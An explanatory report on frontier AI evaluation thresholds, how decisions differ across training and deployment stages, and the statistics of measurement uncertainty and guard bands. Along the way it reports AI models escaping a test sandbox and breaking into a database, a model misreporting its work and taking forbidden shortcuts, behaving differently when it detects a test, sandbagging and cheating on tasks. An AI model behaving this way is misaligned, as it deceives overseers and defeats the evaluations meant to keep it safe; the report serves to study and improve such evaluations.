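# Evaluation thresholds and measurement uncertainty from AI training to monitoring

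## Evaluations, thresholds and the stages of an AI system's life

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, often called frontier systems, test them during training, before release and after customers start using them. These tests are called evaluations. Developers, and increasingly regulators, compare the results with thresholds. A threshold is a level of risk, capability or behaviour that, if crossed, calls for a stated action, such as tighter security or a pause in training.

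The same test result can support continuing at one stage of an AI system's life and stopping at another. Suppose a model scores slightly below the level its developer would call dangerous, on a test that is good but imperfect. The developer may reasonably train for another week, since it can test again and stop the run. It may also reasonably refuse to release the model for anyone to download, since nobody can recall the copies if the test was wrong. The two decisions differ in how serious a mistake would be and whether anyone could still correct it.

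### What a developer can still undo

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts step by step. Developers save the weights at intervals as checkpoints they can return to. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. Setting limits requires a finer division, because early and late training carry different dangers and customers can alter a model after its release.

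| Stage | What happens | What the developer can undo | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model learns to predict text and other data from a very large collection | Stop the run and return to an earlier checkpoint | Theft of the weights |
| Reinforcement learning | The model attempts tasks, often with software tools, and training strengthens whatever earns a reward | Stop the run and return to an earlier checkpoint | Anything the model did outside its training environment |
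| Internal use | Employees use the model for real work | Withdraw access from a known group of people | Leaked data, or faulty work that others have built on |
| Public release | Customers reach the model on the developer's servers, or download its weights | Restrict or close access to the servers | Downloaded copies |
| Fine-tuning | The developer or a customer trains the model further on a smaller set of examples | Delete a variant on the developer's own servers | Variants that others make from downloaded weights |
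| Monitoring | The developer watches live use for misuse and failures | Block users, tighten filters, withdraw an update | Harm that came before the alert |

Tests on unreleased models usually harm nobody outside the company, but one in July 2026 did. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and content. The models, one of them unreleased, were running without their usual guardrails. OpenAI could stop the test, but the break-in had already happened.

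In September a model in training reached the live internet through an error in OpenAI's network settings. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a control that stops further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's account. Stopping a model quickly limits how long it can do damage but does not undo the damage already done.

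Internal use increases exposure because employees may connect the model to the open internet, company messages and code. Transformer points out that internal models increasingly shape the development of their successors, so a model that fudged numbers or hid inconvenient results could introduce errors that persist after it is withdrawn. This is a possibility rather than a recorded case, but it makes withdrawing access a weaker remedy than it sounds.

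A developer can release a model to the public through an application programming interface (API), which connects users to the developer's own servers, or by publishing the model's weights. In a comment to a US government agency on open model weights, OpenAI (2024) said it had offered GPT-3 only through an API partly because it could then broaden access over time and respond to misuse, whereas it could not adjust access to published weights. OpenAI sells API access and named revenue as another motive, so it had an interest in making this argument, but the technical difference is real.

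The same difference applies to fine-tuning, which also casts doubt on earlier findings. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that OpenAI counts both enabling fine-tuning and releasing weights among the changes that can make an existing report on a model's capabilities inapplicable. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and its document compares the published safety policies of twelve companies.

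### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do when someone tries hard to bring out its full ability. This effort, called elicitation, uses prompts, tools and extra training. OpenAI runs its capability tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests on safety grounds, together with the company's best supporting software.

A propensity evaluation measures what the system tends to do. The developer xAI, for instance, uses MASK, a benchmark of honesty, and accepts a system for deployment only if its rate of dishonesty there stays below one in two. (A model could fail almost half the time and still pass, which shows how much depends on where a developer puts the number.)

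Safeguard evaluations measure what the protections in or around an AI system block. For example, xAI worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio to build a set of harmless and restricted questions in biology and chemistry. xAI requires its system to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions. Safeguard evaluations partly overlap with propensity evaluations, because a trained tendency to refuse is also a protection.

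These measurements can suggest different levels of risk for the same model. A model may be able to plan a cyberattack but show no inclination to do so unprompted, and have filters that block most users who ask. Whether this is acceptable depends on the kind of safety argument the developer makes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual ones: the model lacks the dangerous capability, mitigations prevent harm even if it has the capability, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Each argument needs its own kind of test. For example, a low score on a capability test supports the first argument but provides little evidence about the filters.

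The importance of each kind of evidence also changes between stages. During training, OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring because it is less certain of the model's tendencies. It treats those tendencies as more important as the model gains access to the outside world. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can remove the safety layers, so a good safeguard result on the developer's own servers is weak evidence that the downloaded copy is safe.

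### Thresholds of risk, capability, indicator and compute

A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In a well-known example from US civil aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Frontier AI has no threshold this exact. California and New York define catastrophic risk by its severity, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or damage above one billion dollars, but they don't set a maximum probability that a developer could compare with its own risk estimate.

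A capability threshold describes an ability that would call for stronger protection if a model had it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if, among other things, it can automate complete cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys the model. For the higher Critical level, this requirement begins during development.

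An indicator is a measurable quantity, such as a test score, used as a proxy for a capability or risk, and an indicator threshold is a fixed value of that quantity. Magic, a company that develops coding models, chose 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a public programming test, as its threshold. If a model exceeds that figure at the end of a training run, Magic has committed to adopting a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations before substantial further development. Exceeding the threshold justifies a closer look at the model but doesn't mean the model is dangerous.

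Training-compute thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and then imposes further duties on the provider, including evaluation and the reporting of serious incidents. OpenAI accordingly works with two documents, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the legal compute thresholds, and the *Preparedness Framework*, which does not depend on them.

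Most companies have settled on capability thresholds. METR found them in nine of the twelve policies it compared in December 2025, the exceptions being Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Capability is a compromise because it lies between compute and risk in the chain that leads to harm. Compute is easy to measure, and a developer knows it roughly before a training run begins, but it is the furthest from harm. Better algorithms can give a small model dangerous abilities, and some very large models have only harmless ones. Risk is the closest to what society cares about, but it is the hardest to estimate. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the developers' own industry body, attributes this to a lack of historical data, kinds of failure that nobody has yet seen, and the difficulty of modelling how people and institutions will interact with the technology.

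Koessler and colleagues would keep all of these measures but use each for a different purpose. They recommend that companies use compute as a first filter, define risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that its 166 respondents, who were experts, generally agreed that different thresholds should serve different purposes. They also widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk. The survey did not include a direct question about whether thresholds were a suitable tool, so it is better evidence about how to arrange thresholds than about whether to have them. The European code of practice under the AI Act similarly calls for developers to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities,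 including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

The drawback of this compromise is that a capability threshold leaves out how many people would misuse a model, how well they could do so and how well society could defend itself. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict. Vague wording can make a threshold too lenient. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition.

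Thresholds from different companies also measure different things. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much additional harm a model is expected to cause, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same capability can therefore reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. A claim that a model is "below the threshold" is incomplete unless it specifies which threshold.

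### False clearance and false alarm

Because evaluations are imperfect, a developer can judge a system to be below a threshold it has crossed (a false clearance) or above one it has not crossed (a false alarm). For a given test, requiring lower scores for clearance reduces false clearances but increases false alarms.

Astra, then an upcoming model, performed well enough in OpenAI's early tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. In August 2026, before making a final determination, OpenAI paused all activity with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company accepted a possible false alarm to avoid a possible false clearance.

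Later that month, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and was still holding back its largest planned run. Raising the security of its research environments had brought significant costs and delays. OpenAI's monitoring also favors pausing when in doubt, but on a much shorter timescale. When an alert suggests that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

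A developer bears the losses from most false alarms, in idle computers and delayed products, while outsiders bear much of the harm from a false clearance. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how companies set and evaluate thresholds, and that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below them. This is a reason to set the threshold, and decide which kind of error is preferable, before the result is known.

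### Certified limits and an invented example

No formal certificate of safety exists for frontier models. California has come closest to creating one, but its new law falls well short. Senate Bill 813, which the governor signed on September 9, 2026, requires a state agency to designate expert auditors, known as independent verification organizations. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the credential goes to the auditor, not the model. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), designating an auditor does not mean that the state endorses any AI system or model, and developers do not have to undergo an audit. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit is relevant evidence but not conclusive.

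"Certified limit" therefore means only a documented finding here, possibly by the developer itself, that a given system stays below a given threshold. The finding covers the version the developer tested, under the conditions of the test. It may no longer be supported after an update to the model or a change in who can use it and how.

The following example is invented, and its numbers stay the same throughout. A developer has a suite of 200 tasks that test for a dangerous capability, grouped into 40 families of five similar tasks. The developer has set an indicator threshold of 50% of tasks solved, which stands in for a capability no test can measure directly. The model solves 84 tasks, or 42%.

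The model's score is below the threshold. The developer may still want a guard band, which is a margin between the threshold and the highest score it will accept as safely below it. The developer has the same result, 84 solved tasks, when it decides whether to continue training, let its employees use the model and offer it to the public. Months later, when it wants to replace the version in service with a fine-tuned one, it must also decide whether the 42% still describes the new version.

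## Where the uncertainty in an evaluation result comes from

The invented developer's model solved 84 of 200 tasks, or 42%. The count is exact, but the developer wants to know what share of all relevant tasks the model could solve at its full ability, and 42% is an estimate of that share. The standard uncertainty of the estimate is the standard deviation that describes how far the estimate may lie from the true value.

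Random errors vary from one repetition of a test to the next and average out as the test gets longer. Systematic errors shift every result in the same direction. If the developer gave the model poor software tools, for example, the score would be too low by the same amount on 2,000 tasks as on 200.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, write the score on a single task as a sum:

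score = true score + shift from phrasing + shift from settings + shift from context + random error

The settings include how much randomness the developer allows in the model's choice of words, and the context includes the standing instructions the model receives. Jo and Wilson criticize most evaluations for averaging the scores as if all these shifts were noise.

A developer can sometimes turn a systematic error into a random one by varying its cause. For example, a developer who tests a model with only one set of standing instructions can't tell how much their wording affects the score. The spread of scores across ten differently worded sets gives a rough estimate, and the average score depends less on any one wording.

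| Source of uncertainty | How a developer can estimate it | Would more tasks reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Standard error formula | Yes |
| Related tasks | Correlation of results within each family | Yes, if they come from new families |
| Variation between runs | Run each task several times | Yes, and so would more runs |
| Grading | Have experts re-mark a random sample | Only the random slips |
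| Elicitation gap | Add effort in steps and see how far the score rises | No |
| Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance | Compare tests with similar real use, change the cues, read the model's reasoning | No |
| Poor match between test and real capability | Compare scores with results on real work | Only if they are a different kind of task |

### Tasks, families and runs

A different choice of 200 tasks would probably have produced a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, estimates this variation by treating the tasks in a test as a random draw from an endless pool of similar ones. If each task ends in success or failure, the standard error, which is the standard uncertainty due to the draw, is

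SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. For the invented model this is √(0.42 × 0.58 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it runs from about 35% to 49%. To halve the standard error, the developer would need four times as many tasks.

This formula holds only for independent tasks, and the developer's tasks come in 40 families of five. A model that knows the trick behind one task will probably solve others in the same family, so the developer learns less from five related tasks than from five unrelated ones. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which the variance of the average grows:

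design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tasks in a family and ρ is the correlation between the results on two of them. Each task shares its family with m − 1 others, and each pairing adds ρ times the variance the task would contribute alone. With five tasks per family and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.2, from 3.5 to 5.2 points, and the 200 tasks give about as much precision as 91 independent ones.

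Adding tasks to the existing families would reduce the standard error only slightly. Increasing each family from five tasks to 20 would bring the suite to 800 tasks but lower the standard error only from 5.2 to 4.5 points. No number of extra tasks in the same 40 families could bring it below 4.3. If the developer instead reached 800 tasks by adding 120 new families of five, the standard error would halve to 2.6.

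The size of the effect varies a lot between real tests. Using Anthropic models, Miller found that the correct standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, was 3.05 times the naive one, a design effect of about nine. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. So a developer has to measure the correlation in its own suite. Miller's version of the formula does this by multiplying the deviations from the average score for each pair of tasks in a family, then adding up the products.

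Variation between runs arises because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Miller splits the variance into two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between tasks + average variance between runs / K) / n

Running each task more times reduces only the part of the variance that comes from differences between runs of the same task. In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the tasks. Compared with one run per task, two runs cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

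If the hypothetical developer ran each task once, the standard error already includes the variation between runs, so adding that variation separately would count it twice. Running the same 200 tasks five times provides less information than running 1,000 different tasks once, because the five answers to each task are closely related.

Miller advises against reducing uncertainty by turning down the randomness in the model's choice of words. On a true/false test where the model's chances of answering correctly are again spread evenly, a model without randomness always gets right the questions it previously got right more than half the time, and always gets the others wrong. The variation between runs disappears, but the variance between questions triples, and repeating the test cannot reduce that variance. The change may also alter the model's behaviour, in which case the developer is no longer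 testing the system it plans to use.

### Small test sets and statistical models

Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. He recommends them for tests with many questions. The usual objection is that many tests are too small.

If a model fails all 20 tasks in a short test, the formula gives a standard error of zero and a 95% interval from 0% to 0%, which implies that the model can never succeed. But a model with a true success rate of 14% would fail all 20 tasks about one time in 20. Developers should use an exact binomial calculation like this one instead of the formula when the measured success rate is near 0% or 100%.

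The objection matters less in the invented example because the score lies near the middle of the scale and the sample is large enough. The independent units are the 40 families rather than the 200 tasks, but correcting for that number only raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 2.02. The objection would matter much more in a suite with five families.

Hierarchical Bayesian models offer a more general solution. They assign a difficulty to each task and a common effect to each family of tasks, and assume that the family effects come from a shared distribution. When a family has little data, its estimate also draws on results from the other families, so one lucky success doesn't distort it. The analyst also sets a prior, a range of plausible values stated before the test, and a sensible prior rules out an interval of zero width. The same analysis can include differences between runs, graders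 and sets of instructions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also took up statistical models for evaluations in 2026.

Analyzing results with a statistical model requires more assumptions. Jo and Wilson show that the performance an evaluator reports can depend strongly on which model is chosen. For example, item response theory estimates a hidden ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers, so two AI systems with the same percentage correct can receive different ability estimates. With little data, the prior can also determine the result.

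For a suite like the invented one, the clustered standard error is simpler and probably good enough. A hierarchical model requires extra assumptions, which are justified when the test is small or several sources of variation overlap. Neither method can detect an error that affects every task equally, because such an error produces no variation in the data.

### Grading errors

An automatic check, another AI model or a human expert decides whether each attempt counts as a success, and any of them can be wrong. If a grader accepts a fraction f of wrong solutions and rejects a fraction g of right ones, then

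observed score = true score × (1 − g) + (1 − true score) × f

If a model solves 10% of its tasks, and the grader accepts 5% of wrong solutions but never rejects a right one, the expected score is 14.5%, which is 45% higher than the true one. Adding more tasks would reduce the sampling error but not this bias. To estimate the grader's rates of false acceptance and false rejection, the developer can ask experts to re-mark a random sample of both passes and failures, though these estimates have their own standard errors.

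Re-marking is harder when the model misreports its work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested whether Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 cheated on programming tasks. The automatic graders flagged some attempts that looked honest, so peralice first suspected a bug in the graders. A closer look showed that the graders were right, because Fable 5.2 had claimed to use different numbers from those in its code.

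A grader may apply its rules correctly but have the wrong rules. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents perform substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it by algorithm. An agent might write code that passes every automatic test but that no maintainer would accept. Whether giving that code a passing score counts as a grading error depends on what the developer set out to measure.

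### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what someone could make the model do. It can be enormous. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of software flaw. Another project then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. (The last step partly changes the question, since a single attempt and repeated attempts measure different things.)

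A developer can estimate the gap by adding effort in steps and recording how much the score rises each time. If the score levels off, the remaining gap is probably small for the kinds of method the developer tried. A new method could still raise the score, as the better software did for GPT-4 Turbo.

The invented developer concludes from such work that its test understated the model's ability by about 6 points, with a standard uncertainty of 4 points. This means it is roughly two-thirds confident that the gap is between 2 and 10 points. The estimate rests partly on judgement, but leaving out the correction would mean assuming that the gap is exactly zero.

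The corrected estimate is 42 + 6 = 48%. If the sampling error and the error in the correction are independent, their variances add:

combined uncertainty = √(5.2² + 4²) = 6.5 points

A 95% interval now runs from about 35% to 61%, and the indicator threshold of 50% lies well inside it. The naive calculation, which treated the tasks as independent and ignored elicitation, put the whole interval below the threshold.

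With four times as many families, the combined uncertainty would fall only to 4.8 points, because the uncertainty of the elicitation correction would remain. At that point, the developer would gain more from improving elicitation than from adding more tasks.

The symmetrical range is a simplification, because the true gap is more likely to be far above the estimate than far below it. Extra effort rarely makes a model worse, since the developer can keep the earlier method, but it occasionally makes a model far better. A developer that reports "48 ± 6.5" should also state the largest gap it considers possible.

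### Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, OpenAI warned that a model may change its behaviour to suit what it thinks the evaluator wants, which can make misbehaviour look rarer or more common than it is in real use. More capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that seem designed as tests, so a test environment that looked realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

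OpenAI also replays real conversations, with the users' identities removed, to make its tests more realistic. This reduces the artificial cues but doesn't remove them, because another model has to simulate the software tools' responses.

An evaluation can also understate how safely a model behaves in real use. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared six OpenAI models in a safety test with the same models in comparable real situations. The test measured whether the models respected warnings they encountered during long tasks. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a news report in Spanish.

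During testing, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test, far more often than in real use. But when Hsu and Arnesen told a model only that it was being evaluated, its performance did not change significantly. Telling it the correct purpose of the test raised its score substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. Infobae reports that some models guessed they were being tested on whether they would resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading. A model that guesses this could easily mistake a genuine warning for a trap and ignore it.

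The test cases matched the real cases only approximately, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The experiment with stated purposes is stronger evidence because Hsu and Arnesen changed the information themselves. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. The test may therefore still be useful for ranking models, even though its scores are a poor estimate of how often a given model respects warnings in real use.

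Results for one developer's models may not carry over to another's. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of attempts in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The share for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The added line mentions behaviour, so it also hints at the purpose of the test, which fits OpenAI's explanation. peralice spent a couple of days on this work, used a single environment, and calls it very tentative.

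These tests all measure what a model tends to do. In a capability test such as the invented one, the worry is that the model will deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic, in its 2026 Risk Report, thinks models could underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, either on human instruction or by their own choice. Anthropic also said that models might recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believed, and that it measured this imperfectly.

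Some evidence can count against sandbagging. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR had an AI system review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. Such a review depends on the model writing down what actually drives its behaviour. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about the test conditions, and the answers increased METR's confidence in the measurements.

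Including sandbagging in the 6.5 points would be misleading. A model that holds back might be 40 points better than its score, while one that doesn't needs no correction, so an average of the two cases would describe neither. The developer should instead state the assumption that the model made a real effort, and give the evidence for it separately.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measurement of AI ability, and most of the errors described so far affect it. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time the humans needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

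The curve is logistic, which means S-shaped, and has two adjustable numbers. One way to write it is

chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% time horizon and b is the steepness of the fall from success to failure. The two numbers also fix every other point on the curve. If a model's 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour, its 20% horizon has to be 16 hours, whatever the results on 16-hour tasks look like. In a note on the limitations of the measure, METR (2026) points out an odd consequence: a model that improves on very long tasks can receive a lower 80% horizon. The extra successes flatten the curve, which then drops below 80% sooner.

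Confidence intervals are wide when a model solves nearly everything in the suite. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few failures remained to show where its ability ended. METR's David Rein said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar criticism of an earlier part of the curve. Only 14 tasks fell in the range of task lengths it discusses, so one or two extra successes could raise the horizon significantly.

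The choice of tasks also systematically affects the result. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. METR (2026) thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. In March, METR made a further correction that cut the values for recent models by up to 20%.

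Grading can matter even more. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. A confidence interval around any one of these estimates would not show this spread, because each interval is calculated under a single scoring rule.

The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data without treating these times as exact. Accounting for random uncertainty in them widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by only 14%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Including humans' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

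The doubling time of horizons was much more stable and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they grow. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR recruited stronger experts for the harder tasks, which would bias the growth rate. Still, a developer can reasonably trust such a series more for the direction and speed of change than for whether a particular model has crossed a fixed threshold.

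The tasks may also not represent real work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they don't, drawing partly on METR's own list of differences: the tasks allow automatic scoring, involve no other agents and rarely punish mistakes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that the trend greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

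METR has begun to respond to this criticism. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One new task was to design evaluations for METR's own researchers, who found none of the AI designs useful.

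Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt forecasts of how much ordinary work AI will soon do, but it is weaker evidence about dangerous capability. Employees may not try as hard as an evaluator to get the most out of a model, and an attacker needs to succeed only once. Some harmful tasks may also be more like METR's tasks than office work is, because they have a clear goal and an automatic signal of success.

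### Can an evaluation set an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations can show that a model has an ability but never that it lacks one. A model that fails a task might have succeeded with better tools, further training or a new way of using it, and evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have reached the limit of what it can do. A model might also learn missing skills from material it reads while working, or hide what it can do.

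This is a serious challenge to any finding that a system stays below a capability threshold, because such a finding needs an upper bound. Statistics alone can't supply one. The upper end of the invented developer's interval, 61%, is a bound on the score under the stated assumptions about elicitation, and it would fail if the true gap were 30 points. (Even a lower bound needs some care, as GPT-5.6 Sol shows, since an apparent success may be the result of cheating.)

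The best reply starts from a point Barnett and Thiergart concede, that misuse by humans depends only on what people can draw out of the model, not on its full potential. Evaluators can have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training and the ability to train it further for the dangerous task. If evaluators still fail after a serious effort, that is evidence that a less skilled attacker with less access would fail too. This gives a conditional upper bound on what people with no more than a stated level of skill, access and effort are likely to get out of the model.

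Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but doubt that current evaluations achieve it. They doubt this most when the attacker is a state, which may have more resources and expertise than the evaluators, and when a model's weights have leaked or are public, since attackers can then use the same methods as the evaluators.

The reply is also weaker when the concern is a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no human has found. Evaluators can look for signs of this, as METR did with GPT-5, but METR noted that its approach would need considerable work as models rapidly became more capable. Anthropic intends to maintain parallel lines of argument alongside its behavioural tests.

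The claim that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on a model's abilities is too strong for misuse of a well-guarded model, but roughly right for a highly capable model that might be hiding its abilities. A developer that reports an upper bound should name the people it has in mind, the methods its evaluators tried and the access they had. The bound weakens whenever someone finds a better elicitation method, even if the model hasn't changed.

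## Acceptance limits and why they should differ by stage

The hypothetical developer must decide whether the model passes, given a corrected estimate of 48%, a standard uncertainty of 6.5 percentage points and a threshold of 50%. Manufacturers and inspectors face the same problem when an imperfect instrument gives a reading close to a limit, so metrology, the science of measurement, has standard rules for it.

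### Guard bands in metrology

The usual guide to these decisions is JCGM 106, which appears in full in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), one of the eight bodies behind the guide. Metrologists call the threshold the tolerance limit. It applies to the true value, which nobody can observe, while the acceptance limit applies to the measured value. The guard band is the distance between the two limits.

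Without a guard band, an inspector accepts anything that measures on the right side of the threshold. An item that measures almost exactly at the threshold has about a 50% chance of really being on the wrong side. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026), a study of how factories approve production processes, shows that even with a very large sample, a process whose true quality is exactly at the threshold passes about half the time.

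The same can happen with an AI test. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) rates a system as unsuitable for deployment under the tested conditions if it takes unsafe actions at a rate of 20% or more. If an evaluator ran 100 trials and compared the measured rate directly with this limit, a system with a true rate of exactly 20% would avoid that rating 46% of the time.

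A guard band makes one kind of mistake rarer and the other more common, so its position depends on which mistake is worse. When police enforce a speed limit, they mainly want to avoid fining innocent drivers, so the guard band goes above the limit. In OIML's example, a radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, so they issue tickets only from 107 km/h when the limit is 100 km/h. For a dangerous capability, false clearance is usually the worse mistake, so the guard band belongs below the threshold.

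OIML also gives the example of a factory where 10 in every 100 resistors fall outside their specification. Testing with a guard band, the factory sells 84 of every 100, including one defective resistor, and rejects seven good ones. A better instrument can reduce both kinds of error. In a separate OIML calculation without a guard band, cutting the measurement uncertainty to a fifth lowers false acceptance from 0.1% to 0.04% and false rejection from 1.5% to 0.07%.

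The width of the guard band follows from the chance of error that the developer will tolerate. If the error has a normal distribution, the chance that the true value is over the threshold is

P(over) = 1 − Φ((T − y) / u)

where T is the threshold, y is the best estimate, u is the standard uncertainty, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above its mean. Only 5% of the distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. To keep the chance at or below 5%, the estimate must therefore be at least 1.645 standard uncertainties below the threshold:

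acceptance limit = threshold − 1.645 × standard uncertainty

The 95% intervals for the invented model used 1.96 because they left out 2.5% at each end. Here only one end matters, so a tolerated chance of 1% requires a multiplier of 2.33, and 0.1% requires 3.09. ISO 14253-1, a standard for inspecting manufactured parts, uses a multiplier of 2 by default, which limits the chance to 2.3%. An inspector can also skip the guard band and cap the probability of false acceptance directly, as several worked examples do in *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body.

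The 5% has two possible meanings, which Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024) separate in a study of sampling inspection. Sampling inspection is similar to an AI test because a factory uses a sample to estimate a proportion, the share of faulty items. Before the test, a developer can ask how often a model exactly at the threshold would pass, which helps it choose the number of tasks. Afterwards, it has one result and doesn't know the true value, so it needs to ask how likely a model with this result is to be over the threshold. The formula gives 5% for both questions only if the developer had little idea of the model's ability beforehand.

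### The invented model against three acceptance limits

The developer's acceptance limit depends on which sources of uncertainty it includes.

| What the developer includes | Standard uncertainty | Acceptance limit for the measured score | Chance that the model is over the threshold | Result at 42% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks, treated as independent | 3.5 points | 44% | 1% | Pass |
| Choice of tasks, with related tasks in families | 5.2 points | 41% | 6% | Fail |
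| The above and the elicitation gap | 6.5 points | 33% | 38% | Fail |

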